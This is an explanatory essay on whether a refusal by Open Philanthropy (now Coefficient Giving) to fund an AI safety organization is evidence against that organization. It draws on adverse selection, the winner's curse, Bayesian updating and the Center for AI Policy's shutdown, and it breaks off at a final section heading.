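# Whether Open Philanthropy declining to fund an organization signals a bad bet

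## Why some donors count a large funder's refusal against an organization

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, looks for projects worth funding and recommends grants to them. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put the staff at about 110 people and annual giving at more than $750 million. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent its first decade learning how to deploy billions of dollars from Good Ventures. AI safety is only one of the causes it supports, but the field is small and Open Philanthropy is a very large funder in it.

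For most of those years the task was to find enough outstanding opportunities to hit Good Ventures' spending targets, as *An update from Good Ventures* explains. This matters for how a refusal looks from outside. If an organization has money it wants to spend and a staff whose job is to find places to spend it, then turning a project down seems to call for an explanation. (The same update reports that Open Philanthropy had come a lot closer to the targets, which makes the point weaker for recent refusals than for old ones.)

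One common piece of advice for small donors is to look for projects that large funders don't fund. A small donor here is an individual who gives anything from hundreds of dollars to some hundreds of thousands a year and has no grantmaking staff. In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, tlevin (2024), a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, recommended among other things work that large funders cannot discover or evaluate in time, and work in areas they have decided to leave alone. But the projects that large funders don't fund also include those they looked at and thought were bad. Some donors on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, therefore count a refusal by Open Philanthropy against the organization. They mostly call the problem "adverse selection", a term from economics.

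### Lemons, auctions and acting alone

Adverse selection occurs when the options still available tend to be worse than average because better-informed parties have already taken the best ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account, and is part of the work for which Akerlof received a share of the Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Akerlof's model of the car market doesn't use dollar prices, but the mechanism is easiest to see with them.

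Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and the other half are worth $4,000. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell, so buyers offer the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they don't sell. Once buyers realize that only the bad cars are still on sale, they lower their offer to $4,000. None of the good cars sell, even though each is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than its owner was asking.

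With more grades of car, the result can be worse. Akerlof supposes that quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so if both knew each car's quality, they could both gain from trading. But when buyers can't tell, at any price p up to 2 only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price, so nobody buys and the market disappears. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. As premiums rise, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who are sure they will need it.

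When Akerlof's argument is applied to grants, organizations take the place of cars, donors take the place of buyers, and quality is the good an organization does with each dollar. The argument partly fits, because applicants know things about themselves that donors don't, such as what happened with their last grant, and some of them distort the truth a little. But good cars leave Akerlof's market because their owners refuse a poor offer, while good organizations mostly stop asking for money because somebody has given it to them. Something like Akerlof's exit may still happen when able founders with other options give up on fundraising and take jobs. A second difference is that grants have no price that falls as donors grow suspicious.

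The largest difference between used cars and grants is who holds the hidden information. Akerlof writes that with used cars "only the seller knows", but a funder that considered an organization earlier holds much of the hidden information about it. It is as if a mechanic had tested every car on the lot before other buyers arrived and bought the ones he liked.

The winner's curse is often the closer model for this situation. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes it in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Say an item is worth $100 to anyone who gets it, and five bidders estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120. Their estimates are right on average, but the fifth bidder wins at a little over $110 and loses about $10. He made no unusual blunder, but won because he happened to overestimate the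 value the most.

Stein-Perlman (2026) applies this to grants in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post of advice for new grantmakers that calls adverse selection "extremely important" and attributes it mostly to the winner's curse. If a project could have found money elsewhere, a donor's gift makes the difference only when nobody else wanted to fund it. That should lower the donor's opinion of the project to the extent that the others might know something the donor doesn't. This holds even if the others are no wiser than the donor, as long as their estimates contain some information and the donor's own might be too high. Unlike the other bidders in an auction, though, a funder that has not paid for a project may never have looked at it.

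Donors who worry about refusals often also mention the unilateralist's curse, which is a different problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several agents who all want the common good, each of whom can launch an initiative alone that affects all the others. If each acts on personal judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because one agent who overestimates its value is enough to launch it. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten funders, it is about 65%.

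The winner's curse can lead a donor to spend money that would have done more elsewhere, and the unilateralist's curse can lead him to fund work that harms other people. A dull piece of theoretical research carries only the first risk, while a clumsy lobbying campaign that turns legislators against the whole subject carries both. Charity also lacks one of the checks that financial markets have. A sceptic can sell an overpriced share short, but he cannot bet against an overrated nonprofit and can at most give to something else.

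Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the principle's proponents concede that the historical record does not support it.

### The argument from inside a grantmaking fund

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) is the fullest statement of the case by someone who has turned applicants down. Linch was a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety and related work, often with smaller grants than Open Philanthropy's. The post was a warning to new grantmakers and to rich donors thinking of choosing their own grants, though it begins by welcoming them.

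The argument is that established funders usually see a project before an outsider does. People who want money for AI safety work know who gives it and ask them early. If a donor hears of a project through the usual EA channels and it still lacks funding, there is therefore, in Linch's words, a "decently high likelihood" that other grantmakers have already evaluated it. (He excepts projects that a donor hears of through very private networks, which are less likely to have applied anywhere.) Those funders learn things that the public does not, from references, experts they consult and the results of earlier grants, but they seldom publish what they learned. An outsider looking at the projects that remain unfunded sees the applicants' own case and very little of the case against, so the pool looks better than it is.

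The third step carries a good deal of the weight, because if funders published their reasons a donor could simply read them. Linch gives several grounds for silence:

- The assessment may rest on information that the fund cannot pass on.
- Writing up a rejection takes time, and publicly criticizing a small applicant can be unwise and look like bullying.
- The fund regards its choices as highly subjective and does not want others to copy them.
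- Applicants would face a higher cost in applying, and promising ones might stay away.

News of a rejection also spreads less in private than one might expect, because other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF has already rejected a project, and the applicant may not mention it.

Linch then describes about ten cases, with details altered to protect the people involved. In one, an academic sought money for what the application presented as a new line of research on existential safety. None of the fund's grantmakers knew the field, so Linch found a respected scientist in an adjacent one, who said such work was common there. In another, the application had plenty of the right vocabulary and some endorsements from community members, but after careful reading neither Linch nor his colleagues could tell how the work differed from ordinary research into making AI more capable. A third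 applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but had already received a research grant from the fund and produced no results and no explanation. In a fourth case, a colleague raised rumours about the applicant, and Linch looked into them and found enough wrong with the person's integrity or character to decide against funding. He lists credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of such problems.

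Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. The manager checked and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of these projects.

In one case that went the other way, Linch began investigating a few "yellow flags" in an applicant's history, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He gives this as an example of excessive caution doing harm. If the other funder had treated the LTFF's hesitation as a reason to hold back, a sound project might have gone unfunded.

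Linch's cases show that private reasons for refusal exist and can be serious, but not how common they are. He chose the cases partly because they involve possible harm or were otherwise interesting, and says that funders mostly reject projects because the expected results don't seem worth the cost. He also warns that it is risky to assume adverse selection every time. In the discussion under the post, he said that a funder should tell other funders about a scientist's verdict on whether the work is new, or a finding about someone's character. He thought it should keep to itself the bare fact that a proposal fell below its threshold, or a poor opinion of published research that the other funders could read for themselves. By that standard, a fair number of refusals contain no information that a knowledgeable donor couldn't find alone.

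In another reply, Austin, who made grants through the funding platform Manifund, questioned whether the problem deserves much effort. He compared the field to investing in very young companies, where one enormous success pays for 99 failures. If one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth roughly nothing, funding all of them yields +600, and a cautious funder risks screening out the single project that matters. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, the total is −1,000, and careful filtering becomes worthwhile. Austin suspected that the real mix is closer to the first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, had already pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that an investor can lose only the stake, while a bad grant can leave the world worse off than no grant.

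### The argument applied to Open Philanthropy

Linch wrote about his own fund, but others on the Forum have reasoned the same way about Open Philanthropy. In a discussion of earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), one technical AI safety researcher with enough income to be a mid-sized donor said he would be somewhat hesitant to fund an organization that Open Philanthropy had passed over or dropped, unless he understood the reasons and felt comfortable disagreeing with them. He cited the unilateralist's curse and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had probably spent more time on the question than he had, and thought harder about it.

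He then listed weaknesses in his own reasoning. Grantmakers may miss plenty of good grants because of limited time, limited information or noise. He expected to hesitate less within technical AI safety, where he could judge the work himself, but still a bit. Another point in the same exchange was that a withdrawal should worry a donor more than an absence of funding. Renewing a grant is the easiest option, so a funder that stops has probably looked closely and made a decision.

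A Forum essay that "red-teamed" small donations, meaning it made the strongest case against them, gave a more sweeping version of this argument. It argued that, by default, a small donor has little reason to think a project is good if Open Philanthropy has not funded it, and that a project Open Philanthropy has funded has little need of the small donor. To the objection that the staff are not omniscient, the essay answered that people with good ideas would tell them, since anyone who spots an overlooked opportunity can write it up on the Forum, where the large funders will hear of it.

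That answer relies heavily on the Forum. A funder may hear of an idea there but lack the time to investigate it, and some of the evidence for a project, such as a friend's first-hand knowledge of the person running it, is hard to put in a post. The essay partly accepts this. It calls the dilemma a good place to start, then recommends that small donors fund individuals they know well, requests too small for a foundation to process, and projects too odd or embarrassing for a foundation to support. In each of these cases, a foundation could refuse for reasons that have little to do with merit.

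To counter the winner's curse, Stein-Perlman suggests asking other grantmakers what they know, but cautions that part of their view may be secret or too laborious to explain. Professional grantmakers can do this, though they do it unevenly. A commenter under Linch's post said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had shared information semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection and general sensitivity made this hard for most applications. Austin estimated that Manifund had checked with other funders on 2 of its roughly 20 grants. A small donor without such contacts often knows only that Open Philanthropy turned down the organization's request.

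## How much a refusal says about quality

In November 2024, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), whose team handled AI governance and policy, complained that people on the Forum kept misreading the funder's decisions. He wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that the fact of a refusal "says nothing about why we declined", and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Very often, he said, the staff thought a project was good or important but were not the right people to fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

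A donor can still learn something about an organization's quality from a refusal, even if some refusals have nothing to do with merit. Suppose some pupils miss school because they are ill and others because their bus broke down. A teacher can't tell why a particular pupil is absent, but the absent pupils are still less healthy on average than those in class, because the breakdown affects healthy and sickly pupils alike. Similarly, if some refusals rest on merit and the other causes affect good and bad organizations about equally, refused organizations will be worse on average than funded ones.

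### Reasons for saying no

Some refusals do rest on merit. In response to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 hiring post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, someone asked why several well-regarded organizations still needed money when another funder found it easy to support such groups. The grantmaker replied that they had specific information that made them "bearish" about some of the other funder's choices, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices.

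The same reply gave four reasons why an organization the staff rate highly can still be short of money. It may want more of its income from other donors, whose money is scarcer. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and the staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. It may be waiting in a queue. Or it could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar.

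An organization can fall below a funder's bar without being a bad bet. Suppose a funder supports every project that it expects to do at least 10 units of good per dollar. It will refuse a project that would do 9, but a donor whose next-best option would do 7 should still want to fund it. A funder can also change its bar. In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered a threshold from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, an essay about global health giving. A project at 1,500 would have missed the old threshold and met the new one without improving.

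The budget for AI safety has grown even faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. So a refusal from 2024 came from a much smaller programme. The organization still expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones", and says staff time is its main constraint.

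Other projects fall outside the funder's scope or are the wrong size. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophes and discouraged new organizations with broad aims. First grants to a project were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and Coefficient Giving preferred to leave smaller ones to other funders. US law also bars American foundations from giving to political campaigns and requires extra checks on grants to groups it doesn't recognize as charities.

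The Open Philanthropy staff member who advised small donors to look for gaps named work that large funders can't get to in time or have decided to leave alone, work where the law limits the size of a donation, and work that would achieve less if a major funder paid for most of it. Some groups also need a wider mix of donors to stay independent. The staff member was saving for a five-figure donation, having come across enough very good work that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support quickly enough. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has become faster since then, at least for projects it badly wants. In 2026 it approved an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

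Many organizations without a grant were never refused one, so a missing grant doesn't necessarily mean that Coefficient Giving considered the organization and said no. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's funders. When it closed the governance call, it moved staff towards finding and filling gaps, though it still runs some open calls, such as Project Tailwind for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving (2025) also recommended METR, which tests what AI systems can do without human help, to individual donors, while noting that METR was not a grantee. Its whole technical AI safety team backed the recommendation.

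### When the donor behind the funder objects

Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, but Good Ventures decided whether to pay for most of them. In 2024 Good Ventures left a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and stopped expanding into new ones by default. According to someone who recommended grants that year for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, the exits covered many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could be sentient, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community. (That is the circle around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and often worry about AI.)

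Moskovitz explained on the Forum that grants used up his time, energy and reputation as well as his money, and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). A donor would be wrong to take that withdrawal as a finding that the work was worthless.

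The same grant recommender estimated that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and that in the fund's latest round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. If the ordinary bar were 10 units of good per dollar, an excluded group would need 15 to 30. It would be turned down at 14, while a group in a favoured area could get a grant at 11. These are one person's rough figures for late 2024, but they show how a group can do above-average work and still go unfunded.

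People disagreed about how far such exclusions explained the state of right-of-center AI policy work. lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of it. But he said his team had spent years looking for groups that other donors could fund, with millions of dollars available, and had found only a few that looked good enough. If so, a conservative group that stayed unfunded may have failed on merit. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the organizations that lost support, didn't believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff had little contact with most of the people who could do good work in the area.

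Habryka and lukeprog also disagreed about whose opinion a refusal represented. Habryka said that until late 2023, staff had told him it would be very strange for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought was much better than average. lukeprog replied that the AI staff often disagreed about which grants cleared the bar and had never decided by majority vote. If so, some staff may have wanted to fund an organization that Open Philanthropy declined.

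Good Ventures has since reopened some of the funding areas it had closed. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again support work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas case by case. The announcement did not mention high school outreach or the rationality community. A day later, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), still gave some conservative policy groups as an example of outstanding work that might not suit Good Ventures.

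Moskovitz himself has moved a little further. *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's July 2026 announcement of a platform where donors can follow the recommendations of chosen evaluators, lists a tentative figure of about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. The list of 2024 exits is therefore a poor guide to what he would refuse now, although he keeps control of where his money goes, so this does not amount to Good Ventures funding the rationality community again.

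An organization that Good Ventures turns down also has a better chance of getting money from other donors than it once did. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told prospective donors of at least $250,000 a year that it could typically find them AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding. This was a pitch, and it concerned grants picked by staff, so a small donor can't apply the multiple to just any unfunded organization. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Good Ventures already funds everything good.

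### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that an organization is good divided by the chance that it isn't, before the donor hears of the refusal. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a refusal if the organization is good divided by the chance of a refusal if it isn't. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the refusal is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the organization isn't good.

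Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are good, and a funder that reviews everyone on merit declines 40% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It turns down 12 good applicants and 63 bad ones. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that an applicant is good from 30% to 12/75, or 16%.

Now suppose the funder has time to review only one applicant in four, picked without regard to quality, and automatically declines the rest. It declines 85% of good applicants (the 75% it never reads, plus 40% of the other 25%) and 97.5% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio rises to 0.87, and the refusal lowers the chance that an organization is good from 30% to only about 27%. With the same made-up review, the result for other shares, and for a donor who starts at 50%, is:

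| Share of applicants the funder reviews | Chance of being good after a refusal, starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 31% |
| Half | 24% | 42% |
| One in four | 27% | 47% |
| None | 30% | 50% |

Finding out whether a review took place can therefore matter more than the refusal. A donor who learns that the funder read the application closely should lower their estimate from 27% to 16%, and one who learns that nobody opened it should go back to 30%. This is hard to find out from outside. Linch writes that a new grantmaker often can't tell whether earlier funders looked at an application, or whether they rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't concern the new grantmaker.

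Real reviews also vary in depth. For its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving first asked for a short form, which it suggested should take applicants no more than an hour. It aimed to answer most applicants within a week and usually gave no feedback. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and Coefficient Giving investigated some of them further. A refusal of the short form probably reflects a weaker test than a refusal after an investigation. If reviewers taking a quick look decline 60% of good applicants and 80% of bad ones (again invented figures), the 30% chance that an applicant is good falls to 24% after a refusal, rather than 16%.

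The calculation also assumes that the applicants nobody reviews are as good as the rest. If staff skim the applications and set aside the least promising, even an "automatic" refusal is mildly bad news. Finally, the calculation assumes that the funder's evidence is new to the donor. A donor who already has that evidence should change their estimate less than the table suggests.

### Refusals and withdrawals

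A funder that stops supporting an organization has seen what the last grant produced, sometimes in private reports. Among Linch's anonymized cases, perhaps the most common reason for rejection was that the fund had paid for earlier research and found the results too mediocre to justify more. An outsider may have trouble learning that a grant was refused for this reason.

In the same example, the funder that reviewed all 100 applicants accepted 18 good ones and 7 bad ones, so 72% of its grantees are good. Suppose that at renewal it drops one in six of the good grantees and three in four of the bad ones. For every 100 grantees, it drops 12 good ones and 21 bad ones, so a dropped grantee has a 36% chance of being good. This fall from 72% to 36% is much steeper than the fall from 30% to 16% after a first refusal. But a dropped grantee is still a better prospect than a refused applicant because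 it passed the first review, so a donor should count both the original grant and the refusal to renew it.

Losing a grant is little evidence of low quality when the funder leaves a whole category at once. Good Ventures' 2024 exits affected strong and weak grantees in the same sub-cause alike, so the likelihood ratio for any one of them is near 1. lukeprog wrote that in the year before his post, Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organizations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently left. Staff who still recommend a former grantee to other donors evidently think it is worth funding, which is evidence in its favor. A grant can also lapse because the organization wants a wider mix of donors, or because its renewal is delayed.

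### Funders and donors with different aims

"Good" in the formula has to mean good by the donor's standards, but Open Philanthropy uses its own standards when it refuses an organization. One donor on the Forum avoided funding anything Open Philanthropy had funded, as a rule of thumb, because he was 80% confident that its judgment on AI policy was bad. Another Forum member found it bizarre to treat a competent team's choices as strong evidence against an organization, and quoted the saying that reversed stupidity is not intelligence. He said he would have had more sympathy with the simpler argument that work Open Philanthropy funds is less neglected.

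The donor answered that his aims differed from the funder's. He wanted to support groups that put extinction risk first and worked against AI companies, and Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to fund groups that did either. He therefore considered its support weak to moderate evidence that a group's strategy was ineffective. When aims differ this much, a refusal can count in an organization's favour. For example, if a funder declines 80% of the groups a donor would call good and 60% of those he would call bad, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and a refusal raises the donor's probability that a group is good from 30% to 36%.

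His premise about Open Philanthropy is open to question. lukeprog wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, and that organizations Open Philanthropy had directed money to often proposed rules that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. A donor who wants to treat a refusal as a good sign needs to know the funder's preferences quite well, and outsiders often get them wrong.

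The donor also conceded that the heuristic hadn't mattered much, because he had looked at what the groups did. Once a donor has seen a group's strategy, a funder's opinion of it adds little. The funder's opinion adds more when it rests on something only the funder knows, such as a bad reference or a broken contract. In those cases it also matters less whether the donor and the funder share aims, since hardly any donor wants to fund someone who fakes data.

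### Long shots and bad bets

A reviewer may refuse a project because it will probably fail, but such a project can still be worth funding. In both of the portfolios Austin imagined under Linch's post, 95 of the 100 projects achieve roughly nothing. A reviewer who asked only whether each project was likely to succeed would reject nearly all of them. Yet the portfolio whose few failures are modest is worth funding in full, unlike the other, which includes three disasters.

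Suppose a careful funder rejects every harmful project but also mistakenly rejects half of the great ones. In the portfolio with modest failures, this caution lowers the expected total from 600 to 500. In the portfolio with disasters, it turns a loss of 1,000 into a gain of 1,000. Mistakenly rejecting that many great projects can therefore be worthwhile if the same caution prevents disasters, but not if it prevents only modest failures.

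Austin thought that the best projects often don't look good at first. He gave the example of Manifold, the prediction-market company he helped start, which he said looked pretty sketchy when it applied for early funding. The start-up investor Y Combinator and an effective altruism programme in the Bahamas both turned it down before a small grants programme funded it. We can't tell from one success how often this happens, because founders whose projects deserved to be rejected have less reason to talk about it.

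Jeff Kaufman worried that grants could do harm by funding people who do combative and unconvincing outreach, or who decide alone, and badly, whether to release dangerous information. If a funder refuses a project because it expects this kind of harm, a donor can't assume that the most they could lose is their money. A quick refusal is less likely to be based on that expectation. In the AI governance call, staff used the short form mainly to assess an applicant's plan, track record and strategic judgment, and examined the project's risks more thoroughly only if it reached the full application.

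## What happened to organizations that large funders declined

In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, asked the public for money after eight funders had turned it down. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month, so it would have to close within 30 days. People on the EA Forum then debated whether the eight refusals were a good reason for other donors to refuse.

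### CAIP and its eight refusals

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and had ten staff by January 2025. It wanted Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block the release of any system whose audit it found inadequate. In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. He said naming the offices would seriously breach Washington norms, so donors couldn't verify some of his best evidence.

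In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a single half-hour call. If they decided on the basis of that call alone, their grants weren't strong evidence of quality either. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee and about one hour raising a year's pay for them. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, as did Longview Philanthropy (which finds projects for large donors), Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two individuals, JueYan Zhang and the blogger Scott Alexander. Some told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising. Others said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against funding CAIP.

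Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that he knew little about CAIP but would be quite hesitant to fund it without learning more, because of adverse selection. He thought a warning from a third party could be a very good reason to decline, since critics often prefer to stay anonymous. He generally recommended giving in such cases only under certain conditions:

- The donor is confident that the project has little potential to do harm, which Nanda thought was false of political advocacy.
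- The donor has a decent idea of why the funders declined, and disagrees with them.
- Or the donor thinks so little of all the funders that their refusals hardly matter.
- The donor knows enough to make an informed judgment, and the grantmakers don't know much more.

If a donor applies the first condition strictly, no lobbying group that the large funders have declined can qualify, however good its record. The second is hard to meet when funders don't explain their decisions, because a donor then has no reasons to disagree with. Nanda said he couldn't tell from outside whether CAIP was offending people or crowding out better groups. Green-Lowe answered that these were great criteria, and that he would probably have accepted a funder's judgment if it had come with details of that kind, but he had received only verdicts.

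In its refusal, which Green-Lowe later published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. It also set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, which US tax law leaves free to lobby, because donations to them get worse tax treatment and money for them is scarce. So the refusal rested partly on merit and partly on the higher bar. Green-Lowe objected that Open Philanthropy gave no scores or benchmarks, which left him and any donor unable to check its doubts.

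Some of the other refusals were much less detailed. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that it knew of more promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a form rejection in March 2024, and when Green-Lowe wrote again a year later, his email went to a spam folder. The fund's manager eventually referred him to two people with more Washington experience, one of whom had already told Green-Lowe that he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. The eight refusals are therefore weaker evidence against CAIP than they appear, because the funders hadn't all evaluated it equally closely.

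One forum member guessed that funders were reacting to the departure of Thomas Larsen, a well-connected co-founder who left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after CAIP began. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time left before superintelligence, and wanted to do more research and writing. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had given his departure far too much weight. It was some evidence about CAIP, since Larsen had seen the organization from the inside. But a donor who had already taken it into account would be counting it twice if they also treated the funders' reaction to it as evidence.

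A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who had worked in government relations pointed to hostile press coverage that tied AI safety groups to their wealthy backers. Such coverage might deter a famous donor from funding a good group, but it hardly affects someone giving $500. Another commenter suggested, without much confidence, that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, and also noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, had funded CAIP. Nanda doubted that political caution was the whole explanation, because cautious funders could have recommended CAIP to bolder donors or said publicly that they thought well of it.

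### The shutdown

By the summer of 2025 CAIP could no longer pay its staff, and it stopped operating. In a post-mortem published that September, a former employee conceded that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved. According to the post-mortem, CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders never settled on a clear direction, and the resulting disagreements contributed to two founding members leaving early. The former employee had at first mostly blamed funders' dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after several people familiar with the funders said those mistakes were the main cause.

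The post-mortem also criticized the funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. The funders worried that a weak group would take up time that politicians might have given to a better one, and that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. The former employee accepted that these risks justified some extra caution, but argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. A very rough estimate in the post-mortem put direct advocacy at less than 3% of AI safety funding, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%.

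This partly supports Nanda's warning. The appeal mentioned staff turnover but not how badly some of the hiring had gone, which some funders may well have known. The people who blamed CAIP's faults may also have been partly reasoning backwards from the refusals. Nobody the former employee spoke to argued that CAIP had done more harm than good, so a donor who gave in 2024 probably risked wasting money more than causing damage.

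CAIP's closure is no further evidence against it. If ten good lobbying groups and ten bad ones each had a month's money left and every funder declined them, all twenty would close, so closing is equally likely whether a group is good or bad. If congressional offices had stopped meeting CAIP's staff, that would have been evidence against it, because the people CAIP was trying to persuade would have been judging its work.

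Closing also cut short the best test of CAIP's strategy, because its staff expected Congress to act only after a disaster or the growth of a mass movement, and were building relationships to use then. Since CAIP closed, other donors have put a lot of money into AI politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI safety PACs, committees that raise money to influence elections, had become a major funding force. Evidently many donors don't share the view that politics is a poor way to make AI safer. But paying for election campaigns is different work from briefing congressional staff, so their donations are weak evidence of whether CAIP was good at its job.

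### Green-Lowe's complaint about grantmakers

Green-Lowe thought the refusals resulted partly from how AI safety funders make decisions. Using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, he surveyed the AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A few had worked for mainstream charities, where they might have learned to apply for grants but not necessarily to evaluate applications. He also counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on these teams, and suspected that this tilted their decisions towards research.

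He had spent five years reviewing applications for homelessness services, where the judges used a written scoring system. A rehousing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Applicants knew the system in advance and could see everyone's scores afterwards.

AI safety funders had nothing like this. Open Philanthropy published criteria for its governance grants but weighed them "holistically". The LTFF scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Green-Lowe objected that each score was still one person's overall impression. He added that these grantmakers can't easily learn from their mistakes. A malaria funder can track whether malaria falls, but an AI governance funder may not find out which grants helped until it is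 too late.

One grantmaker answered that explicit targets invite abuse, since a group scored on its number of congressional meetings could schedule hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. An LTFF manager said the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately included people with different principles. Another LTFF manager had once liked the idea of measuring projects in "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million reductions in the risk of catastrophe), but came to think such estimates were too difficult to do correctly. One reply to the suggestion that funders hire more staff was that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that a part-timer takes just as long to vet but may do only a quarter of the work.

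A points system suits homelessness services better than lobbying, because an inspector can count a shelter's beds. Some of what a funder learns about a lobbying group, such as a private complaint from a congressional aide, would be hard to put on a public scorecard. Green-Lowe also went too far in arguing that grantmakers who can't even roughly estimate a project's benefit should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy. Grantmakers that unsure about single projects would also struggle to rank the categories. But he has a point that matters for donors, who can learn less about an applicant from a refusal when the decision depends more on which grantmaker happens to read the application.

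### Lightcone Infrastructure and PauseAI US

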